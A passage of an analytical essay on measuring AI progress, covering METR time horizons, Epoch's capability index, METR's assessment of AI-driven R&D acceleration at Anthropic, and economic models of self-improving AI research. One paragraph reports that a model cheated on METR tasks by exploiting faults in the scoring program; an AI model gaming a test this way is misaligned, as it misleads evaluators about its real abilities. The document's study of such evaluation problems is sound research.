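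The measured horizons fall faster than that as the required success rate rises. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and Mythos Preview's was about five times shorter. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% on the original tasks, but 27 minutes at 80%. If METR's curve holds at high reliability with a β of 0.86, 99% success would take nearly eight more doublings instead of six. METR has not measured 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks, but it expects them to follow a similar trend.

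In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR also extended the trend by only six months, to set an upper limit on what OpenAI might be able to build in that time. The doubling time matters even over this period, since the horizon would grow by a factor of about four if it doubled every 89 days, but by less than two if it doubled every 207 days.

### Too few long tasks

To estimate a system's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the system can do and tasks that it can't. By early 2026, the best models could do most of the tasks METR had. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which made it difficult to put an upper bound on its ability. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. But the interval around that estimate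 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so Lee thought the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein also described the measurement as "extremely noisy".

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Estimates above that length depend heavily on the shape of the fitted curve, because METR has few tasks that long. The longer tasks in the November set address this problem, but they make it harder to tell how much of the change since March comes from better models rather than different tasks.

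A model can sometimes also cheat, getting a passing score without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR searches for such runs automatically and by hand, and human reviewers decide how to rescore them. Metavert reports that in June 2026 METR could not give a robust time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated, and the estimate took three very different values depending on how METR treated the cheating runs.

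The obvious ways to score a run in which the model cheated all have drawbacks. Counting it as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, excluding it assumes that the remaining runs are representative, and counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Because there are so few long tasks, reclassifying a handful of runs can change the 50% point a lot.

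### How reliable the human times are

Extending the set of tasks means timing people on longer tasks, which is slow and expensive. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set, and relied on estimates for the rest. Even the measured times come only from people who finished, and on the longer tasks in the original set, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded.

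In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's results rest on a very small and biased sample of people. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they had about five years' experience on average. They were skilled but didn't know the projects they were working on. When METR tried its method on problems in its own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If that ratio held for longer work, a task that took a contractor a month would take a maintainer between one and four working days. AI systems' results were consistent with the contractors' times, so a one-month horizon would mean a month of work for someone new to the project.

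If the times that tasks take humans were all overestimated by the same factor, the forecast would shift by a fixed number of doublings. An error that varies with task length is worse, because it changes the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues found an example in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems for which other people had estimated the human times. METR's contractors tried four fixes rated at under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Underestimating the times for easy tasks makes weaker models look worse than they are, so progress from weak to strong models looks faster. This probably helps explain why the doubling time on SWE-bench Verified was about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. Estimated times for METR's longest tasks could introduce a similar error in either direction.

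The time a task takes humans may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. It found that difficulty for AI hardly rises for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long, but rises steadily at most other lengths. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

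This casts doubt on some of the growth between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at one hour, because much of it fell within the easy range. It can't explain the growth since then, which was all above 30 minutes. METR's measurements rose from one hour in February 2025 to at least 16 hours in March 2026, or at least four doublings in 13 months. Correcting for the easy range would make recent progress look faster compared with earlier progress.

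METR has also proposed a measure that compares costs instead of task lengths. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes this "expenditure horizon" as the budget up to which an AI system gives better value than human researchers working on the same improvement. The measure still depends on how long people take to do the work. For its first test, speeding up the training of a language model, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours for each 1 per cent gain, and priced their work at $150 an hour.

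### An S-curve through the same data

Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential curve because it fitted the data well with only two parameters, while a straight line and a hyperbola fitted poorly. They didn't use an S-curve because early data can't show where the curve's ceiling is. METR adds that it has seen no evidence of slowing.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disagreed. In February 2026 they fitted an S-curve to METR's readings for 15 leading models, the latest of which was GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. Their formula was:

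h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the steepness and timing of the curve. They found that growth was fastest on 6 June 2025 and has slowed since. Their curve's typical error was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the S-curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in minutes, whereas METR had minimised errors in the logarithm of the time horizon. Predicting 20 minutes for a model with a 10-minute horizon is an error of a whole doubling, but in minutes it counts no more than predicting 200 instead of 190. Minimising errors in minutes therefore makes the fit depend almost entirely on the last few models. The S-curve also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that comparing curves fitted in such different ways was not fair.

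They also proposed an explanation for a plateau. In their second model, an AI system's horizon depends on its basic ability multiplied by its skill at step-by-step reasoning, each of which follows its own S-curve. They estimated that growth in basic ability peaked in November 2024 and that growth in reasoning would peak in June 2026. When several technologies with S-curves arrive in turn, the product of their contributions grows roughly exponentially until the last one levels off, so a plateau would follow unless there were another breakthrough.

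The simple S-curve failed quickly. An S-curve grows fastest halfway to its ceiling, and this one grew fastest around June 2025, when METR's estimates were about 100 minutes, so its ceiling must have been about three and a half hours. METR had already published an estimate of 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, though the interval was wide enough to include the ceiling. Mythos Preview's interval starts at 8.5 hours. The January tasks gave higher estimates for recent models, but raising the ceiling by 55 per cent, the largest increase METR reported for any model, would bring it to about five and a half hours, still below Mythos Preview's interval.

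The two-part model is harder to judge because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Both forecasts were too low. METR's original trend line reaches only four or five hours in mid-2026, but Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours by March. Since then, GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of a working week and the continued doubling are evidence against a plateau beginning in the summer of 2026, though both results come from a new set of tasks.

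Ge and colleagues said their purpose was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast. They could attribute the later growth to a new breakthrough, much as Kurzweil explained how progress could continue after one technology levelled off. To test that explanation, they would have to identify the breakthrough and measure its contribution separately. They are still right that past measurements can't rule out a plateau.

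The time horizon could also grow faster than the exponential trend predicts. Kwa and colleagues point out that an AGI able to match experts on tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon. If such a system ever arrives, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential, and a forecast that assumes a constant doubling time will give too late a date.

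## Measuring whether AI progress is speeding up

AI progress may already be accelerating. If AI systems are causing this by helping to build their successors, the acceleration may well continue. Acceleration is harder to measure than speed because it takes more data and because the result can depend on the units.

### How the scale affects acceleration

A time horizon that grows from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 hours in successive years is accelerating when measured in hours but growing steadily when measured in doublings. Measured by the square root of the number of doublings, it is slowing down, with yearly gains of 1, 0.41 and 0.32. All three scales rank the systems in the same order, and nobody can tell from the readings alone which scale is right.

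The general rule takes two lines of calculus. Let y be the original measure and z = g(y) the same measure on another scale, where g is any smooth, increasing function. Then:

z′ = g′(y)y′

z″ = g′(y)y″ + g″(y)(y′)²

Here z′ is the speed on the new scale and z″ is the acceleration. The last term depends on g, which can be chosen to make the acceleration positive, negative or zero. Anyone who says that smooth progress is accelerating therefore has to justify the choice of scale as well as the data.

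When the speed of progress changes suddenly, the ratio of the new speed to the old is the same on any smooth scale. Converting a measure y to another scale g(y) multiplies its speed y′ by g′(y). If y′ jumps at some moment while y itself doesn't, g′(y) has the same value just before and just after, so it cancels when one speed is divided by the other. Suppose a time horizon doubles every eight months until it reaches one hour, then every four months. At one hour, its speed doubles on both scales, from 1.5 to 3 doublings a year and from 5.2 to 10.4 minutes a month.

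This works only right at the break. The horizon grows by 39 minutes over the year before the break and by 420 minutes over the year after it, almost 11 times as much. Measured in doublings, it still grows only twice as much. The comparison also fails if the measure itself jumps at the break, because g′(y) then has different values on the two sides.

### The break of 2024

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index estimates the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The scale is set by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

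Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. It also found that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. Epoch AI notes that both accelerations roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem step by step before answering.

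The timing doesn't fit that explanation perfectly, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, five months after the break in the ECI. Progress also sped up among models without reasoning training. In a newer table from Epoch AI, their best score rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in the 11 months from there to GPT-4.5. Part of the break may therefore reflect an unusually slow year after GPT-4, but that slow year is itself uncertain because the 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130.

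The two breaks also don't match closely. If the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon were smooth scales for the same ability, a sudden break in that ability would appear in both at the same time and with the same ratio. Epoch AI found a ratio of 1.9 in April for the ECI and 1.4 in October for the time horizon. The difference could be due to noise, a gradual change, or the two measures tracking somewhat different abilities.

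The time horizon and the ECI also aren't independent evidence, because both depend heavily on tasks that software can score and they cover many of the same models. If test questions leaked into the training data, or developers began to train for this kind of test, both measures would rise faster even if other abilities did not. Nguyen and Fithian found an easy stretch among METR's shorter tasks, which would also exaggerate the break in the time horizon but can't explain the break in the ECI.

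### One change of speed or continuing acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indexes, one built from mathematics tests and the other from WeirdML V2, which tests models on writing machine-learning code for unusual problems.

| Curve | Formula | Speed of progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
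| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Two independent lines | Changes once, with a possible jump |
| Line with a possible break | Break placed by the data | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but less and less |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Keeps rising |
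| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at a finite date |

The time horizon is already in logarithms here, so a single line means a constant doubling time. Every curve below the first three means that it keeps shrinking.

A curve with more parameters can always fit past data more closely, so Epoch AI compared the curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early data, measured its errors over the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also checked whether dropping a single observation would change which curve predicted best, and whether the results were similar under four ways of choosing which models to include.

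Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. The pair of separate lines fit those three best overall, with a one-off jump when reasoning models appeared and a slope two to three times as steep afterwards. Several other accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. Because of the jump, the figure of two to three times also depends on the scale.

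WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed an acceleration. Still, the three measures that accelerated are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and reward the correct ones. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

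More recently, Epoch AI reported that the best ECI score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training.

A trend made of two straight lines and one that keeps accelerating lead to very different forecasts. Suppose an index gained 14 points last year. If it stays on a straight line, it will gain 42 points over the next three years. If its annual gain doubles each year, it will gain 28, 56 and then 112 points, for a total of 196.

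A single increase in speed and a continuing acceleration also point to different causes. A new training method could raise the speed once. If AI systems were speeding up AI research, the speed should rise repeatedly, because each better model would help more with the next. The break in 2024 is therefore poor evidence of such feedback, and the straight line since then is some evidence that the feedback was weak until mid-2026. This evidence is limited because a slow acceleration looks almost straight over two years, and because Epoch AI's table includes models only after their release, while AI companies use newer ones internally.

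### Revenue as a yardstick

One way around the problems with benchmarks is to look at what customers pay. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd adds up the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the part of 2026 he covers. Revenue reflects the value of AI in real work, including work that can't be scored automatically. He thinks revenue is more likely to understate that value than overstate it, because competition from free models holds prices down.

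Revenue growth has clearly accelerated, even on a logarithmic scale, but Todd points out that the mix of companies explains much of it. OpenAI's revenue has been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic becomes a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate rises even if each company's stays the same. If OpenAI starts at 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, and Anthropic starts at 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third. The industry would really be accelerating only if Anthropic kept growing tenfold once it was the larger company, and Todd leaves that open.

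The same thing can happen to an index that follows the best model from any developer. If one company improves faster than the leader and overtakes it, the index bends upward at that point, even if neither company has changed speed.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence that AI is now speeding up its own development comes from METR's study of research at one company, Anthropic. The study ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and used staff interviews and data on training, computing power and unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

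The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a simpler version, that the company made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

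Overall, METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that software can check. Infobae gives METR's range for the speedup as 1.3 to 3 times, which is wider than the interval for the AECI alone. NDTV reports that METR's team had some disagreements about the evidence.

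The estimate relies on models that the public can't use. METR had scores for three of them, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks these unreleased models rule out the possibility that the pace changed only once, with a step up at Claude Mythos. With public models alone, he writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* on his blog thezvi, one could argue for that.

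Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the technical report that accompanied the model, shows why the story was plausible. The company's earlier models had gained 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, which put it about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 came out later but was less capable, and scored only one point above the trend.

Epoch AI's public scores show a similar pattern. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's best ECI score rose by 12.9 points a year. The table shows how fast it has risen since then, measured to different end points.

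| Last model counted | Date | Points a year since September 2025 | Compared with the earlier rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 16.4 | 1.3 times |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 22.4 | 1.7 times |
| Claude Opus 5, which did not beat Fable 5 | 24 July 2026 | 19.1 | 1.5 times |

A difference of twelve days in early summer changes the ratio from 1.3 to 1.7. A step near the end of a short series looks very much like a steeper slope, and researchers can distinguish the two only with results from later models. METR's conclusion therefore depends heavily on Models 2, 3 and 4.

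The field as a whole has sped up less than Anthropic. In Epoch AI's table, the best score from any developer rose by about 12.8 points a year from September 2024 to October 2025 and by about 18 points a year from then until June 2026, or 1.4 times as fast. This ratio is sensitive to the starting point. If the first period starts with o1 in December 2024 instead of o1-mini in September, its rate falls to 9.5 points a year and the ratio rises to 1.9. The scores are uncertain by two or three points in either direction, so a single straight line is also a reasonable summary, as Epoch AI concluded.

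Part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with OpenAI. Its best public model was 3 points behind GPT-5 in September 2025, so 3 of the 15.6 points it gained by June 2026, when its Fable 5 led the table, closed that gap. A company can catch up by adopting methods that others have already found, so a forecaster interested in AI generally should give more weight to the slower figure for all developers. However, METR's assessment did not cover other companies' unreleased models.

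The ratio of 1.9 does not depend on the scale only if the speed changed suddenly in October 2025. But METR thinks AI's contribution has been growing over time, which suggests a gradual change. In that case, the ratio compares average speeds over long periods, and a different but equally reasonable index could give a higher or lower ratio for the same models.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

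METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it calls this very uncertain. It reached the figure partly by ruling out other causes. It is confident that the company did not speed up by scaling its training compute faster than before. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but METR thought none of them could explain why it had lasted.

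Ruling out other explanations for fast progress shows that AI is the main cause only if the list of explanations is complete. Several smaller changes, arriving one after another, could keep progress fast for a year. METR therefore needs positive evidence that AI saved researchers enough time to matter, and most of that evidence isn't public.

The visible evidence is weak. In informal polls on the company's Slack, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same factor. Someone who does half of a job 12 times as fast and the other half at the usual speed finishes the whole job less than twice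 as fast.

Staff told METR that research advances mainly through people working with AI's help, and much less through AI working alone. METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

It also listed reasons its estimate of the acceleration could be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Epoch AI's table gives this some support because it shows a slow year after GPT-4, although most of that year came before METR's baseline, which starts in March 2024. The estimate could soon be too low if AI takes over more research tasks.

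### Comparison with Anthropic's own reports

Anthropic had published lower estimates. According to Mowshowitz, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's assessment, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7 times, and METR explained that its own figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. One would expect such an increase if the pace were still rising, but the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 easily covers both 1.7 and 1.9.

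According to Rodriguez, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to produce two years of progress in one, and the company plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by then. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold.

METR partly disagreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration then under way. METR's Ajeya Cotra, who described herself as a reader of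 the assessment, went further, writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

METR's central figures don't quite settle whether AI's contribution meets the threshold. If Anthropic now makes two years of progress in one, and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the extra year, then AI alone raises the pace to about 1.8 years of progress per year. This is just below the threshold, but the gap is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number.

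This was METR's second objection to an Anthropic risk report. In May, METR (2026) had found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. That report relied on a survey of how staff used the models. METR criticised the small sample and the wording of the questions, and said it is hard to get accurate answers from such surveys. It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

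The biggest weakness of the November assessment is that outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. According to Infobae, METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

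Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help competitors speed up too. He agreed that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, said it was hard to know by how much, and promised the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

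There are two reasons to doubt that METR wrote what its host wanted: it takes no payment from AI companies for this work, though it accepts access to their models and free use of them, and its conclusion contradicted the August risk report. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors might well welcome news that its models are improving twice as fast as before.

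Outsiders will be able to check the acceleration, though perhaps not its cause, once Anthropic releases models as good as the ones METR saw. If the ECI behaves like the AECI and Anthropic had continued at its old pace, its best model of October 2026 would score about 160, which Fable 5 had already passed in June. The score would be about 167 if the company took one step up with Fable 5 and then returned to the old pace, and about 171 if it has kept up 1.9 times the old pace since autumn 2025. The last two figures are only four points apart, so it may take another generation of models to distinguish a single step from a lasting acceleration.

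## What keeps progress fast, and whether AI can speed it up

AI has improved quickly partly because companies have spent more on it every year. Progress should slow if their spending stops growing so fast, but it may speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. Much of the current disagreement about when transformative AI will arrive is over which effect will be larger.

### The inputs behind the speed

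*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, splits the growth of effective compute into three factors. Each year, computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these multiply effective compute by about 11 a year, which the report rounds down to ten.

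On a logarithmic scale, rising spending accounts for 38 per cent of the growth in effective compute, better algorithms for 45 per cent and cheaper hardware for 17 per cent. If companies held their spending constant while algorithms and hardware kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year. A tenfold increase would then take about 18 months instead of 11.

That calculation is too optimistic, because improving algorithms also costs money. Researchers find better ones largely by running experiments, which use a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. It also cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold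 a year. A company with a frozen budget could not keep adding experiments and researchers at that rate, so its algorithms would probably improve more slowly too.

### Why steady progress takes growing effort

Moore's law shows how a steady trend can depend on growing effort. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in a 2020 study that doubling the number of components on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by 2014 as in the early 1970s.

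Economists often describe this with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to software, it gives the growth rate as:

g = L^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of the software, meaning how much a given amount of computing power can achieve, and L is research effort. The exponent λ is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easier ideas.

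If L stays constant, growth slows as A rises. To keep growth steady, research effort has to grow fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty. The long-run growth rate is therefore:

g = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

Economists call λ/β the return to research. It is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research effort. If research effort starts growing half as fast, software eventually improves half as fast.

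The return for Moore's law was high, at roughly five, because chip density doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and 2014 while research effort doubled about four times. Even so, the growth in effort mattered a great deal. With λ at 1 and the number of researchers held at its early level, the model gives about ten doublings instead of 21, and each doubling would have taken nearly eight years by 2014. The graph of chip density alone doesn't show this dependence on growing effort.

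### How long the inputs can keep growing

Training runs for leading AI models have used four to five times more computing power each year since 2010, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. They also report that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. Power, capital and the size of the economy could all limit this growth.

Spending that grows 2.5-fold a year rises almost a hundredfold in five years. An industry that started by spending half a per cent of world output on hardware would by then be spending about half of world output. Staff numbers have a similar limit, since a company with 1,000 researchers that tripled its workforce every year would need 243,000 after five years. We can't tell from these calculations when growth will slow, but neither rate can last for decades.

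Forecasters disagree about when the slowdown will begin. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) forecasts that growth in computing will start slowing around 2029. Toby Ord expects appreciable slowing from 2027, according to a 2026 discussion of his essays on the Effective Altruism Forum. In 2025, he argued that reinforcement learning needs far more extra computing for each gain than earlier training methods did.

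The time horizons METR published in November 2026 show no slowdown yet, but this is only weak evidence against Ord's argument, because the period it covers has not begun. A slowdown could also be gradual. In Jones's model, when effort starts growing at a different rate, software growth moves toward its new rate over several doublings.

Commercial success could postpone a slowdown, because better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips to build still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model and point out that companies already benefit from it, although AI companies still finance most of their spending from outside investment. Investors are paying for products they expect to exist later, so a loss of confidence could slow the growth of computing well before an electricity shortage does.

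### When AI does the research

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument that AI could speed up progress. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

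Cunningham and colleagues point out that Good's conclusion doesn't follow, because even if each machine is better at designing machines than the last, the next improvement may also be harder to find. Jones's model gives the conditions under which Good would be right.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, on a fixed number of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Replacing L with A in the formula gives:

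g = A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

Growth therefore speeds up only if λ is greater than β, which means the return to research is above 1. The table shows one example with a return above 1, one below 1 and one at exactly 1. In all three, the first doubling takes a year.

| λ | β | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 3.3 years |
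| 0.8 | 0.8 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.3 | 12, 17, 24, 34, 48 | 75 years |

In the top row, every doubling of A makes growth about 1.4 (2^0.5) times as fast. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, so the growth is hyperbolic. According to Genewein and colleagues, Ray Solomonoff first applied hyperbolic growth to self-improving AI in 1985. In the bottom row, progress slows down even though AI does all the research, because each round of improvement adds less research effort than the next round requires.

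So the fact that ideas become harder to find doesn't settle whether AI can speed up progress. Ideas for better chips became much harder to find, but the return was still about 5, far above 1. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a return of roughly a third. The question for AI is where the return for its software falls in this very wide range.

### Estimates of how strong the feedback is

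Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that automated research could set off runaway progress. They relied partly on older studies of software, including computer vision and linear programming, in which doubling research effort had more than doubled efficiency. These fields are narrow, and some have only a few years of data, so they are a weak guide to the returns to AI research in general.

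Cunningham and colleagues, nine economists and AI researchers, estimated the feedback from AI to its own progress while people still do much of the work. They asked whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the amount of computing stopped growing, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues start from estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year, which makes the return to research 1. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's ECI score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points have to triple research effort, so each point has to make AI research about 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, based on what AI companies' engineers say about their own productivity. They conclude that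 the feedback was still too weak to sustain itself in September 2026, though it was getting stronger.

The conclusion depends heavily on numbers that nobody outside the companies knows. One estimate cited in the paper is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, and everything else unchanged, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the observed 9 per cent. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than threefold, the return is lower than assumed and the threshold is higher.

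A feedback loop that cannot sustain itself can still make progress much faster. At 9 per cent per point, each improvement leads to about 0.59 times as much further improvement. Over many rounds, this would make long-run software growth 1/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4, times what the other inputs would produce alone. METR's finding in November 2026 that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, is therefore compatible with feedback above or below the level needed to sustain itself. Below that level, progress would settle at a higher speed and still depend on growing supplies of chips and people.

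In a note published in July 2026, two of the economists described their calibration as very loose and a first draft (METR, 2026). They thought several bottlenecks could make an acceleration fade, but they did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Two ways for the loop to fail

The basic model treats many weak researchers as equal to one strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks this is implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

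Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing. An acceleration needs both:

- If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do hold everything back. With his estimate of how well one task can substitute for another, unlimited computing could raise research output about sixfold if AI can do half the tasks, or about 370-fold if it can do 90 per cent of them.
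- If only capability improves, the same computers have to cover more and more tasks, and there are too few AI researchers for each.

Each kind of progress has its own return to research, and both returns have to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the return for capability from the growth of METR's time horizons and the range of research task lengths. His central estimate is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) for capability and 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency. In simulations that drew each uncertain quantity at random from its range, a self-sustaining acceleration occurred in 49% of runs.

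The 49 per cent figure mostly reflects ignorance about how fast efficiency improves, so it shouldn't be read as the chance that acceleration will happen. The central estimate of that rate is so close to the threshold that a result near one half was almost inevitable, and published estimates differ by a factor of ten. Acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 per cent of the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments and training, so it can't show whether a shortage of computing for either would stop the loop.

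In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether the computing power needed for experiments limits how much AI can speed up its own development. If every idea needs a large experiment to test it, a million extra AI researchers would only lengthen the queue for the same computers. But if researchers can compensate with better ideas or smaller experiments, AI can keep speeding up AI research. Whitfill and Wu fitted two economic models to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In one, research work could substitute for computing power quite easily. In the other, which accounted for experiments having to grow along with the leading AI models, it could not. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

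### Thorstad's, Ord's and Naam's objections

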